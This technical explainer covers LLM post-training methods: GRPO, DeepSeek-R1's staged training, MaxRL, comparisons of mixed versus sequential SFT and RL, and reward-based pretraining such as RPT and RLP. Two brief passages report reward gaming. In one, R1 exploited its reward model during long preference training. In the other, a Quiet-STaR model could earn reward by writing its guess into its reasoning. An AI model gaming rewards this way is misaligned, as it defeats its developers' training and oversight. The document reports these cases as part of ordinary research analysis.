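Suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. With two successes, the advantages would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and with three, they would be +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If all four attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero.

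GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped formula and adds a KL penalty. It doesn't use a value function, which saves a lot of memory because a value function is usually another model about as large as the policy. DeepSeek also argues that it is hard to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be correct, since a reasoning model may later notice and fix its mistakes.

However, GRPO's advantage over PPO may be more practical than fundamental. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual setting of $\lambda$, which controls how much it relies on the value function's predictions, did considerably worse than GRPO. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, which minimizes this reliance, PPO came close to GRPO.

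### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers became much longer. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown demonstrations of this during RL.

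The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its coefficient was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but not limit its total distance from the base model.

R1-Zero's reasoning built on what its base model had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

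R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, by alternating the two methods:

1. SFT on a few thousand readable solutions. These were correct answers from R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers from the RL-trained model and kept only the correct ones. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
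4. RL on both reasoning and general tasks, with reward models scoring the general answers.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage (all scores in per cent):

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
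| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Stage 1 improved the model's mathematics, although the model still scored lower than the fully trained R1-Zero. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as R1-Zero did, so the better comparison is with the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began. Training on a few thousand examples achieved most of the gain that took R1-Zero thousands of RL steps, partly because the examples came from R1-Zero's successful answers.

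The later stages mostly improved the abilities they trained. RL on reasoning added 15 points on AIME and 6 on AlpacaEval, while the final stage, which rewarded human preferences, added 2 on AIME and 25 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward model. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% compared with 88.1%.

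These scores cannot show whether alternation is the best design, because the data, the reward and the amount of training all changed from one stage to the next.

### Recipes in 2026

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of open-weight models, reports that SFT followed by RL is still common. Several developers now run this sequence many times in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using SFT and then GRPO for each, and then combined more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation.

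In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher judges every token. One common version gives each token the advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 10%, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 20% and −2.3 when the teacher gives it 1%. The data comes from the student, as in RL, but every token gets its own signal, as in next-token training. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable in training, so it instead compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. DeepSeek prefers distillation to averaging the specialists' parameters or training one model with RL on everything, both of which often weaken the specialists' skills.

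Other reports describe the same pattern. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agent tasks and one for alignment. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses several teachers. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation comes before RL rather than after it.

Most of these recipes begin with SFT, and Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why that could help. They prove that on-policy distillation gives less noisy updates than training on the teacher's answers when the student is already similar to the teacher, but its updates can be much noisier when the two are far apart. SFT can bring the student closer to the teacher before on-policy distillation starts.

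Other developers train a single model throughout. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran RL on one subject at a time, starting with human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics, code and software repair. RL raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score over its SFT version by 14.4 points on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, but by only 3.0 points on a graduate-level science test. Training on later subjects rarely undid what the model had learned from earlier ones.

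*Limite 1B* (2026), which trained a much smaller model, alternated SFT and RL because long RL runs became unstable at its high learning rate. SFT raised pass@k but could disturb the behaviour that RL had taught, so *Limite 1B* averaged the model's parameters from before and after SFT.

### Reinforcement learning as training on successes

When DeepSeek selected R1's correct answers and used them for SFT, it was doing something very close to REINFORCE. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Wrong answers drop out of the REINFORCE gradient, leaving

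$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]
= p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the model's distribution over its correct answers only. The average on the right is the gradient of next-token training on those answers. REINFORCE is therefore next-token training on the model's own successes, with each prompt weighted by its success rate.

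That weighting favours easy prompts. If the model solves one prompt 8 times in 16 and another once in 16, the first contributes eight successful answers to the update and the second only one. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) removes this imbalance by maximising $\log p$ instead of $p$. Since the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, the success rate cancels:

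$$\nabla_\theta\log p
=\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta p
=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, Song and colleagues compute an estimate $\hat p$ of the success rate from the sampled answers and give every success a weight of $1/\hat p$. If 8 of 16 answers succeed, each success gets a weight of 2. If only one of 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 16. Both prompts now have a total weight of 16.

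MaxRL also has a close connection to pass@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* starts from the series

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Taking the gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. With $N$ attempts per prompt, averaging the gradient over the successful answers gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

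The methods differ in how strongly they push up the success rate of easy and hard prompts. These are the weights each one puts on $\nabla_\theta p$:

| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Exact maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1 | 4.1 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 8 in 16 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15 in 16 | 1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the true success rate is 1 in 16, MaxRL's weight averages 10.3 rather than 16, because about 36% of batches contain no success. GRPO also emphasises hard prompts, but it gives just as much weight to prompts that the model almost always solves.

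The MaxRL paper compares the method with GRPO by training two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four tests, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its coverage at large $k$ exceeded the base model's in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO's often fell below the base model's. When generating many attempts, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. MaxRL does not always train faster, though. On a small, fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

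These experiments did not include agents working over many turns. MaxRL also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. For graded rewards, Song and colleagues point to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that counts answers above a threshold as successes and averages over all thresholds.

### One formula for both methods

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the gradients of SFT and many RL methods as a product of four parts, which they call the unified policy gradient estimator:

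$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\times\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\times\hat A\times\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The last part, $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$, is the direction that makes a token or answer more likely, and every method uses it. The advantage $\hat A$ determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Dividing by the probability $\pi_{\text{den}}$ gives rare tokens larger updates. A probability of 1% multiplies an update by 100, while 50% only doubles it. The mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 where clipping switches an update off and 1 elsewhere.

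| Method | Mask | Denominator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | Current probability | Always 1 |
| REINFORCE | None | Current probability | Reward, often minus a baseline |
| PPO | Clipping | Probability when sampled | Estimate using a value function |
| GRPO | Clipping | Probability when sampled | Reward compared with the group |

For SFT, the product reduces to $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the log-probability. Lv and colleagues derive the formula from a single objective, which is to maximise the expected reward while staying close to a set of demonstrations. The objective's gradient is the REINFORCE gradient plus a multiple of the SFT gradient, much like InstructGPT's mixture of rewards and pretraining text.

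They conclude that SFT and RL can train a model together "without intrinsic conflict". The algebra does not fully support this, because any two objectives can be added into one, even if their gradients point in opposite directions. In the prime-number example, a demonstration of 29 made the equally correct 23 less likely, while REINFORCE made it more likely.

### Where the likeness ends

A demonstration can teach a model an answer that it rarely gives, whereas REINFORCE and MaxRL reinforce only answers that the model itself generates. Song and colleagues' version of the likelihood loss can also use correct answers from another model. The learner then imitates those answers, so the update is generally no longer the gradient of the learner's own $\log p$.

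RL can also learn from failures. The practical version of MaxRL subtracts a baseline, so with one success in 16 attempts, the success gets an advantage of +15 and each failure gets −1. As in REINFORCE, the baseline mainly reduces noise, because making failures less likely has much the same effect, on average, as making successes more likely. Ordinary demonstrations contain no failures, but SFT can include them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such variant, RIFT, which gives correct reasoning a fixed positive reward and incorrect reasoning a fixed negative one.

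The target of training also differs, because $\pi_\theta^+$ consists of the model's own successes and so changes with every update, unlike a fixed corpus. Ideally, each update would preserve the proportions among correct answers, but real updates use small samples, and their random errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues studied a model that repeatedly trains on its own answers, all with the same reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected variety of its answers falls even though no answer has an advantage. A common answer can displace others by chance, and the next round of training starts from that narrower set. They propose a KL penalty that preserves the proportions among correct answers while leaving the overall success rate freer to rise.

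## Is it better to mix the two methods or run them in order?

For short post-training on mathematics, the best evidence favours running SFT first and then RL. Several papers had reported that mixing the two worked better, but software bugs and poor settings had weakened the SFT models they used for comparison. For training as a whole, small experiments suggest that overlapping the two kinds of data can help, mainly by preserving what the model learned earlier.

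### Five ways to mix demonstrations into RL

Mixed methods show the model expert solutions during RL, so it can learn from problems it never solves while still training on its own attempts. Five of them use the same training set, about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, but differ in where they use the expert solutions.

LUFFY puts the expert solution into the GRPO group. The model makes seven attempts at each problem, and the expert solution joins them as an eighth. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is now 1/8 instead of zero, so the expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. (LUFFY leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

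The expert solution causes a problem for PPO's ratio $\rho$, because the probability that an outside expert gave each token, which belongs in the denominator, is usually unknown. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, explain that researchers normally set it to 1. The ratio then equals the model's own probability, $\pi$, and a token with a probability of 1% gets only a ninetieth of the push that a token at 90% gets. But the surprising tokens are the ones the model most needs to learn. LUFFY therefore replaces $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The weight on each token's log-probability gradient becomes

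$$\frac{\lambda\,\pi}{(\pi+\lambda)^2}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, for example, the weight is 0.083 for the 1% token and 0.090 for the 90% token.

The other four methods work as follows:

- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training. During RL, it collects problems that the model fails to solve, runs SFT on expert solutions to them, and then goes back to RL.
- SRFT adds the SFT loss and the RL loss together in every batch. It adjusts their weights according to the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.
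- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT, which Lv and colleagues based on their unified formula, uses SFT on a problem if every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise. According to Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, the share of SFT data in HPT falls to 2% towards the end of training.

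All five teams reported better results than SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhong and colleagues found averages 19.0% on six mathematics tests before this training. The reported averages after training were 50.1% for LUFFY, 51.8% for Prefix-RFT, 52.7% for HPT and 53.2% for SRFT. ReLIFT's team omitted one of the tests, and its scores on the other five average 52.3%.

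### Two bugs and a low learning rate

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the SFT models in these comparisons were much weaker than they should have been. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, caused most of the shortfall.

A full batch of demonstrations often does not fit into a graphics card's memory, so the software processes it in portions, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, the component that turns gradients into parameter changes, in the computer's ordinary memory. In this mode, a change made in September 2024 caused DeepSpeed to pass on only the first portion's gradient, without showing an error message. If the software split 64 demonstrations into eight equal portions, the model learned from only eight of them.

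The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, another training library, averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged each portion of the batch first and then averaged the results. Suppose one portion has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the bug gives 1.5 because each token in the short portion counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

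Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each bug by training SFT models with and without it. On five mathematics tests and one general test, the model with both bugs averaged 48.3%. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, fixing only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. An implementation in a third library, verl, scored 53.8%, which suggests that the repaired version is correct.

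SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, its training settings. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times lower than the other teams', and the batch was twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with SRFT's settings, the model averaged 48.3%, compared with 53.8% with the settings used for LUFFY and ReLIFT.

The DeepSpeed bug affected the SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran in verl and did not use DeepSpeed. LUFFY trained its SFT baseline with the faulty software, and Prefix-RFT reused that baseline. It is less certain that the bug affected the ReLIFT and HPT baselines, because neither team has published its full SFT settings.

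### The corrected comparison

With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL beat all five mixed methods on mathematics. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the corrected results averaged over three training runs. "Other subjects" covers three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen | Other subjects, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
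| ReLIFT | 48.8 (rerun) | 59.5 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, corrected SFT alone came within about a point of SRFT, the best mixed method, and running RL afterward added almost five points. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with much less mathematics in its pretraining, SFT followed by RL scored twice as high as the best mixed method.

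The training records help explain the gap on Llama. After SFT, Llama could already solve about 60% of the training problems when RL began. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Both methods gave the model expert solutions to learn from, but most of each batch was its own failed attempts.

Extra computation does not explain the difference in mathematics scores. The full pipeline used roughly twice as much compute as LUFFY, by Limozin and colleagues' count. But the version with only 50 steps of RL, run at a higher learning rate, used little more than half as much compute as LUFFY and still beat every mixed method on mathematics.

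The comparison has several limits. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one training run each, and took the other methods' scores from their papers. Their LUFFY rerun averaged 46.3% on mathematics, almost four points below the published result, so the reruns may underestimate mixed methods. The main comparison on Qwen does not depend on the reruns, because 57.0% also beats every published average. On Llama, the SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt, which may explain part of the gap. SRFT still scored higher outside mathematics, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

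Limozin and colleagues also did not test a mixed method on a model that had already gone through proper SFT. They note that mixing might help in that case. Their results undermine the claim that mixing can replace the SFT stage, but don't show whether it could improve the RL stage that follows.

### Later evidence

None of the five teams appears to have published a reply, but a paper by Zhong and colleagues about six months later does report a mixed method beating SFT followed by RL on the same model, problems and tests. The method, MOER, develops the idea behind Prefix-RFT. The model sees all of the expert's reasoning at first, and this shrinks to the first tenth over training. If the model's continuation leads to a wrong answer, MOER replaces it with the full expert solution, and training collapsed without this replacement.

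MOER averaged 49.1% on mathematics, ReLIFT 48.6%, LUFFY 48.4% and SFT followed by RL 48.2%. These differences are small, and the baseline again looks weak. On the six tests that Limozin and colleagues used to study the bugs, Zhong and colleagues' SFT model averages 44.4%, lower than even the version with both bugs. The cause could be a bug, the settings or something else. Whatever the cause, corrected SFT alone reached 52.2% on the mathematics tests, so MOER's result does not show that mixing beats a well-trained sequence.

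The two bugs do not affect every study that uses SFT. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models in several languages, reports checking for both and finding that neither applied, because its optimizer stayed on the graphics card and its library already had the fix for averaging. A weak SFT baseline can also make other new methods look good. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports that SFT on a better mixture of data outperformed a method that rewards a model for predicting the next stretch of text.

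Mixing may make more sense when demonstrations are scarce. Yan and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 128 expert solutions, chosen at random, and used RL on the remaining problems, which came with only final answers. On the 128 problems, their method trained the model to prefer the expert's solution to its own attempts. The method matched mixed methods that had the full set of demonstrations. Problems with known answers are much easier to find than expert solutions, which are expensive to produce.

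Some evidence suggests that SFT should come before RL for agents, but it does not test mixing the two. *ACLArena* (2026) applied RL to search tasks without SFT first. The model produced fewer correctly formatted actions, and more of its attempts hit the length limit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, starts with SFT on nine million examples, followed by seven more stages, including three for agents.

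### Mixing across the whole of training

Song and colleagues mix data over a much longer period. They treat pretraining text, midtraining text, demonstrations and the model's own correct answers as sources of examples for one next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)=-\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_{s,t}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $q_{s,t}$ is the distribution of examples from source $s$ at time $t$, each with a prompt $x$ (empty for ordinary text) and a text $y$. Each source has a share $\lambda_{s,t}$, and the shares add up to one. RL fits into this formula because MaxRL amounts to next-token training on the model's own successes. Training in the usual stages is the special case where one source at a time has a share of one. Song and colleagues call the general version unified training.

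The first experiment used a model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text. The task was to solve logic puzzles about which floor of a tower each person lives on. A midtraining corpus of 510 million tokens contained worked solutions to puzzles whose clues referred to people in fairly simple ways, such as "Ava's best friend". The RL puzzles added new combinations, such as "the best friend of the person directly above Ava".

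The staged models finished pretraining, made one, two or four passes through the worked solutions, and then began RL. For the unified models, the researchers mixed worked solutions into the last fifth of pretraining, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens. They also added 4 to 64 worked solutions to each batch of 512 attempts during RL. The researchers trained both groups with MaxRL for the same number of updates.

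The best staged model solved 24.5% of puzzles with eight or nine people and 16.9% of puzzles with ten or eleven. The best unified models did better on both, and also on puzzles with twelve people, a size neither group had trained on. However, Song and colleagues tried 25 unified combinations and only six staged ones, which gave unified training more chances to produce a high score.

The advantage appeared only during RL. Before RL, the best staged model solved 87% of puzzles with familiar types of clue, while the best unified model solved 52%. The staged model was also slightly ahead on the new combinations. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar effect in ordinary post-training, where a model that looks better after SFT can end up worse after RL. In *PriFT* (2026), for example, an SFT variant called DFT produced a stronger model than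 ordinary SFT, but that model then gained less from RL, especially in coverage. Developers who choose a model by its scores before RL may therefore choose the wrong one.

### When staged training won

Which method was more accurate depended on the compute budget, counting all computation from pretraining onwards. On both the smaller and the larger puzzles used in RL, staged models had the highest accuracy at intermediate budgets, while unified models did best at the smallest and largest budgets. On the twelve-person puzzles, unified models were more accurate at almost every budget.

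The coverage results are less clear, because Song and colleagues describe them in two ways. In their main discussion, they report that staged training gave better coverage relative to compute on the puzzle sizes used in RL. In their appendix, they report that unified training was ahead at the smaller and larger compute budgets.

Song and colleagues also tried averaging the two losses separately and adding them with a fixed weight, much as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. This often worked better on the larger puzzles, so the gains did not depend on putting everything into a single loss. The best weight varied from one setting to another.

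### Retention and later learning

Mixing had a larger effect on how much the models retained from pretraining. Before RL, the unified puzzle models and a model that had only been pretrained each had a loss of 2.54 on ordinary text. The staged model that later did best in RL had a loss of 12.4, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The lowest loss among the staged models was 4.1.

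The staged baseline is extreme because its midtraining consisted entirely of puzzle solutions. The second experiment used a more realistic corpus, with web text, mathematics, code and reasoning, and the staged model forgot far less.

That experiment used a model with 0.76 billion parameters, which went through pretraining and midtraining in the usual order. Song and colleagues then compared two uses of another 240 million tokens. The staged model trained on them first and then did RL on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The unified models did the same RL with the extra text mixed in, at up to 5% of the tokens. Afterwards, Song and colleagues gave several of the models a further round of RL on programming problems, with no extra text. All scores are in per cent:

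| Measure | Before RL | Staged | Unified, 0.5% | Unified, 2% | Unified, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pass@1 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Mathematics, pass@32 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 37.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 51.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, pass@1 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
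| Programming, pass@1, after further RL on programming | – | 26.4 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |

Mixing barely changed accuracy on mathematics. It improved general knowledge and science, but removed the programming gain that mathematical RL otherwise produced. A model trained with RL and no extra text scored 20.3% on programming, so the mixed-in text seems to have caused the loss.

After the further round of RL, the ranking on programming reversed, and the model with the most mixing scored highest. It finished 2.4 points ahead of the staged model on two tests with 542 problems in total, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Two unified models also overtook the staged one in a separate round of RL on general questions outside mathematics.

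The timing of the extra text matters too. One schedule started at 2% and fell to zero halfway through RL, averaging the same as a constant 0.5%. It raised programming accuracy from 16.5% to 18.9% and kept the gains in science, but lost part of the improvement in predicting the midtraining text.

A KL penalty towards the pre-RL model did not give the same benefits. Song and colleagues' strongest penalty reduced forgetting but clearly hurt mathematics performance, and none of the penalties matched the knowledge scores of the unified models. This is probably because a penalty can only keep the model close to what it already knew, while extra text can also teach it something new.

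### Why the two studies are compatible

Limozin and colleagues asked whether a single mixed stage can replace SFT followed by RL in a short period of post-training. The mixed methods they studied begin RL with a model that has not yet trained on the expert solutions. Song and colleagues' unified puzzle models had processed between 133 million and 2.1 billion tokens of worked solutions before their first RL update. In both studies, the more successful models trained on demonstrations before RL began. Song and colleagues also found that introducing demonstrations earlier and keeping some during RL can help.

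The two studies also measured different things. Limozin and colleagues looked mainly at mathematics scores at the end of training. Mixing made almost no difference to those scores for Song and colleagues' larger model either, but it helped that model retain other knowledge and learn the next task.

The results support training on demonstrations first, then keeping a small share of other text during RL if the model needs to stay good at other things. The evidence for keeping other text is still thin. Song and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, mixed data during pretraining only with the smaller model, and trained on one RL task at a time in most runs. Neither study tested agents on long tasks, and in both, the models began learning from their own attempts only after pretraining had ended.

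## Can rewards be used during pretraining?

Rewards can improve a model during pretraining, at least a small one, but most research on "reinforcement pretraining" starts from a model that has already been pretrained. Ordinary text can supply the rewards. The training software shows the model part of a document, lets it reason about what comes next, and scores its prediction against the real continuation, so nobody has to write questions or label answers. Song and colleagues' unified training instead takes its rewards from problems with known answers, and pretraining on self-play data uses no human text.

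### From STaR to Quiet-STaR

The idea grew out of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. As *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes it, the model answers a set of problems, the software discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the next-token loss. DeepSeek later filtered R1's answers similarly.

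STaR needs problems with known answers. Quiet-STaR (2024), also led by Zelikman, instead rewarded a model for reasoning that helped it predict the next tokens of a text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can earn this reward without real thought by writing its guess for the next token into its reasoning, which raises that token's probability.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training: a reward for a match

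Dong and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), appeared in June 2025. At position $t$ in a text, the model writes out its reasoning and then a prediction $y$. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the start of } x_{\ge t} \text{ and ends where a token ends}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x_{\ge t}$ is the true text from that position on. Suppose the text continues "charge size and decreases with distance", and the model sees it up to "charge". The predictions "size" and "size and" both earn 1. The prediction "magnitude" earns 0, although it would fit just as well. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO compares them.

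"Pretraining" is a loose name for this experiment. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already been through pretraining and had then learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The data was not ordinary web text either, but 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Dong and colleagues tested how often the model predicted the next token correctly in problems held back from training (all scores in per cent):

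| Positions | Starting model, no reasoning | Starting model, with reasoning | After RPT, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.6 | 3.3 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 29.5 | 1.7 | 33.6 |
| Hard | 20.4 | 1.4 | 23.8 |

The starting model was very bad at this task when it reasoned first, so a large part of RPT's training went into learning to do the task at all. The gain over predicting directly was three to four points. RPT also raised scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro (from 68.9% to 71.1%) and SuperGPQA (from 36.1% to 39.0%).

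The comparison with next-token training is weak. The starting model scored 51.2% on 200 reasoning questions. Its score rose to 56.3% after RPT but fell to 10.7% after further next-token training on the same problems. The score probably fell because the written solutions lack the long reasoning that the model had learned to produce, and training on them made it stop reasoning that way. Both runs used the same corpus, but Dong and colleagues don't report whether they used the same amount of compute. They also don't compare RPT with ordinary RL on the answers to the same problems, which would show whether predicting the text adds anything.

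### RLP: a reward for helping

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, published by NVIDIA in October 2025, returned to rewarding thoughts that help. A thought $c$ earns

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the true next token. The first term is the log-probability the model gives that token after thinking, and the second is the log-probability from a baseline that does not think. A thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. One that lowers it to 0.1 earns ln 0.5, or about −0.69. On average, the reward equals the amount by which thinking reduces the next-token loss.

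This reward can differ between thoughts even when the model rarely guesses right. A thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.1% to 1% gets a reward of ln 10, or about 2.3. With RPT, eight attempts that each have a 1% chance of a match would all get 0 about 92% of the time.

The baseline is a copy of the model that lags behind it, moving 0.1% of the way towards the current parameters after each update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say this lag keeps training stable, but their formulas imply that the baseline has no effect on the updates. RLP samples several thoughts at each position and subtracts their average reward from each reward. The baseline's log-probability is the same for every thought, so it cancels. With only the two thoughts above, the advantages are +1.61 and −1.61. If the baseline had given the true token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the rewards would be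 0.22 and −1.39, but the advantages would be unchanged. So when every thought makes the prediction worse, the least harmful one still becomes more likely. The baseline only lets researchers see whether thinking helps overall.

RLP updates the model only through the tokens of its thoughts and omits the ordinary next-token loss, so it is an extra stage. Hatamizadeh and colleagues place it at the end of pretraining. Unlike RPT, RLP started from base models, which had not been through SFT or RL.

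### Same text or same compute?

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one of them, Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave RLP 170 million tokens of question-and-answer text and compared it with next-token training twice, once on the same amount of text and once with roughly the same compute:

| Training | Tokens of text | Average score on mathematics and science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
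| Next-token, same text | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token, similar compute | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

Matching the compute of the two methods removed about a third of RLP's lead. The remaining five-point lead is the best evidence for RLP, but the next-token runs may have been undertrained. Their learning rate peaked at one millionth, which is normal for RL but very low for next-token training. They also used batches of six million tokens, so the run on 170 million tokens made only about 28 updates, compared with 200 for RLP. Poor settings also weakened an SFT baseline in the studies of mixed training.

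A longer run used a billion tokens of general pretraining text, and the next-token baseline trained on the same text with far less compute. The starting model averaged 31.2% across eight equally weighted tests, compared with 35.1% after next-token training and 38.7% after RLP. The published averages count science twice, which makes RLP's lead look larger. RLP was only one or two points ahead on most mathematics tests. Its biggest lead was 14 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where next-token training had lowered the model's score.

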